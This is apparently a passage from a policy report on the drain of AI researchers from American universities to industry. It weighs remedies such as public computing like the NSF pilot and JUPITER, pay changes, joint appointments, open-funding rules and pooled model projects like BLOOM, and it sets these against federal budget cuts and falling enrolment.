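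The NSF opened a pilot version in January 2024, and by autumn 2025 it had given several hundred projects time on government and company machines. Much of the pilot relied on gifts that companies can stop giving, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia. In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to $35 million. That is a little over 1 percent of what the task force wanted, enough to share out computing time but not to buy much of it.

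Giving eight H100s to each of the 12,000 AI researchers at American universities would take 96,000 chips, which would cost $1.7 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. Researchers don't all train models at once, so a quarter of that might be enough. Those 24,000 chips would cost about $420 million a year, or $2.5 billion over six years, which is close to the task force's figure of $2.6 billion. This crude estimate suggests that the original plan was about the right size.

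Europe already has a public machine with about 24,000 comparable chips, JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025. By October, the European programme that co-funds it had chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that support AI researchers and start-ups. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips. But JUPITER also has to serve other fields, such as climate science and physics, and Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, roughly 700 times JUPITER's.

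Public machines make larger projects possible. Two universities could train Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, because they had the Swiss national supercomputer. There is little evidence on whether public machines also persuade researchers to stay. They should help, since Gonzalez says computing is what his colleagues would find hardest to give up. But university researchers usually have to apply for time and wait, while company researchers can often start the same day. A few weeks' allocation on a shared computer won't be much of an attraction for someone used to a company's machines.

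### Pay

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that universities should not try to match the companies' offers. They write that the most important results in science come from large groups building on decades of shared work. They would have universities raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit the growth of star professors' salaries, and compete on intellectual freedom.

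Sanders and Schneier's evidence for teamwork includes a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. This doesn't settle the matter of pay, because companies work in teams too, and Google DeepMind is one of the institutions the two praise. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that a football club pays Cristiano Ronaldo so well because he makes the whole team better. The reader had also found much more cooperation in a large industrial lab than among the professors at an elite American university.

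The figures partly support Sanders and Schneier. Among the top 1 percent of AI researchers, industry pay exceeded university pay by about $1.55 million a year in 2021, in 2015 dollars. American universities employ about 120 of these researchers, so closing the gap would cost roughly $186 million a year if companies didn't raise their offers in response, but they surely would. The same money would give each of the 12,000 university researchers about $15,500 a year.

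Spreading the money would reach the young researchers who are most likely to leave, many of whom have never had a good salary. But the typical researcher who moves to industry earns 63 percent more, and $15,500 covers only part of that increase. The money would matter more to a student deciding whether they can afford to finish a doctorate than to a postdoc with an offer from Google.

Sanders and Schneier also cite the lower pay in company jobs that allow publishing as evidence that researchers value recognition and freedom as well as money. As companies restrict publication, that freedom should become a stronger selling point for universities among researchers who care about it. Universities will find some other attractions of company jobs harder to offset. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, mentions the labs' data and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public,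 The News International reports.

### Joint appointments

A university that can't outbid a company for a professor can share the professor with it, as universities often did with company labs before ChatGPT. A professor who works part-time at each can keep teaching and supervising doctoral students, who may also get access to the company's computers.

There is little evidence on how well part-time appointments work. Gofman and Jin counted partial departures together with full ones, so their main results cannot show whether students do much better with a part-time professor than with none. A professor who spends four days a week at a company may keep the title but supervise hardly any students.

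The other difficulty is keeping university researchers independent of companies. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could check at four leading universities had at some point taken money from large technology companies. A professor paid by a company is in an awkward position when a student finds something unflattering about its products. Economists face a similar problem. Tiku writes that AI companies have hired professors to produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and that some observers worry about how corporate backing affects it. Houssard found that teams of academics and company researchers also publish formally much less often than academics alone.

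Universities can reduce these risks by requiring in the contract that students' work stay outside the company's review, that the professor disclose the arrangement in every related paper, and that the arrangement end after a fixed number of years. Companies would probably accept such terms more readily from a strong department, because they want access to its students.

### Grants and pooled projects

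Funders can require openness, which past experience suggests works better than encouraging it. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to put papers from work it had funded into a free archive, and few did. Congress made this a condition of funding from 2008, and within about four years roughly three-quarters of the papers were there. Conference checklists that include questions about code but don't require its release have had much less visible effect. Agencies could extend the rule to code, training logs and weights, although preparing a codebase for strangers takes far longer than uploading a finished paper. The rule would not apply to companies that take no public money, and it would not help keep researchers in universities.

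Pooled projects address the shortages of both computing and people. The largest early example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. More than 1,000 volunteers, coordinated by Hugging Face, worked on it in 2021 and 2022. They trained it for about three and a half months on 384 chips of a French public supercomputer, and published the weights, the code and a long account of their decisions. BLOOM was as large as GPT-3 but did worse than comparable models on many English tests, partly because the team spread the training over 46 languages.

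Apertus, OLMo and Marin have since done better for their size with smaller, more permanent teams. They have the best record of any remedy discussed here because they have already produced models that outsiders can study in full. Stanford HAI's directors want to go further by linking university research centres on several continents to share computers, data and engineers.

Universities have a harder time keeping researchers in public science when hundreds of people share the credit for one paper, because a hiring committee can't easily tell who did what. Sanders and Schneier propose that universities count public goods, such as maintaining open-source software, in promotion decisions. Universities could do this at very little cost and, unlike most of the other remedies, without a government's permission.

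### Federal money and student numbers

American plans for public computing, better stipends and pooled projects depend heavily on the federal government, which has become a less reliable source of money. For the 2026 budget year, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion, while keeping the agency's AI spending about level. Congress refused and in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than before.

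The budget hardly reflects the disruption. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants. That spring it offered 1,000 graduate fellowships, half the usual number, and added 500 later. AI has fared better than most subjects, but an AI group also needs mathematicians, statisticians and students who trained in other departments. A young researcher comparing a university post with a company's offer has to consider that the grant funding the post may be cancelled halfway through.

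Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026 and by 18 percent over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported that October. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 percent over the two years. Public science loses far less than 27 percent of its recruits, because most graduate students in computing are studying for a master's degree and few of them will ever publish research. The loss of fee income may do more harm. Master's students often pay full fees, and the Becker Friedman Institute points out that universities use income from teaching to support their other work.

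Foreign students earned 67 percent of American master's degrees in AI software subjects and 55 percent of the doctorates in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. It expects both figures to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign applicants. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and most of the recent drop came in a single year.

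Most of the graduates behind the recent rise in new AI doctorates, which encouraged Stanford HAI, had enrolled before the pandemic. A doctorate takes five or six years, so if fewer people began one in 2025 and 2026, universities will not see the full effect on the supply of new researchers until about 2031.
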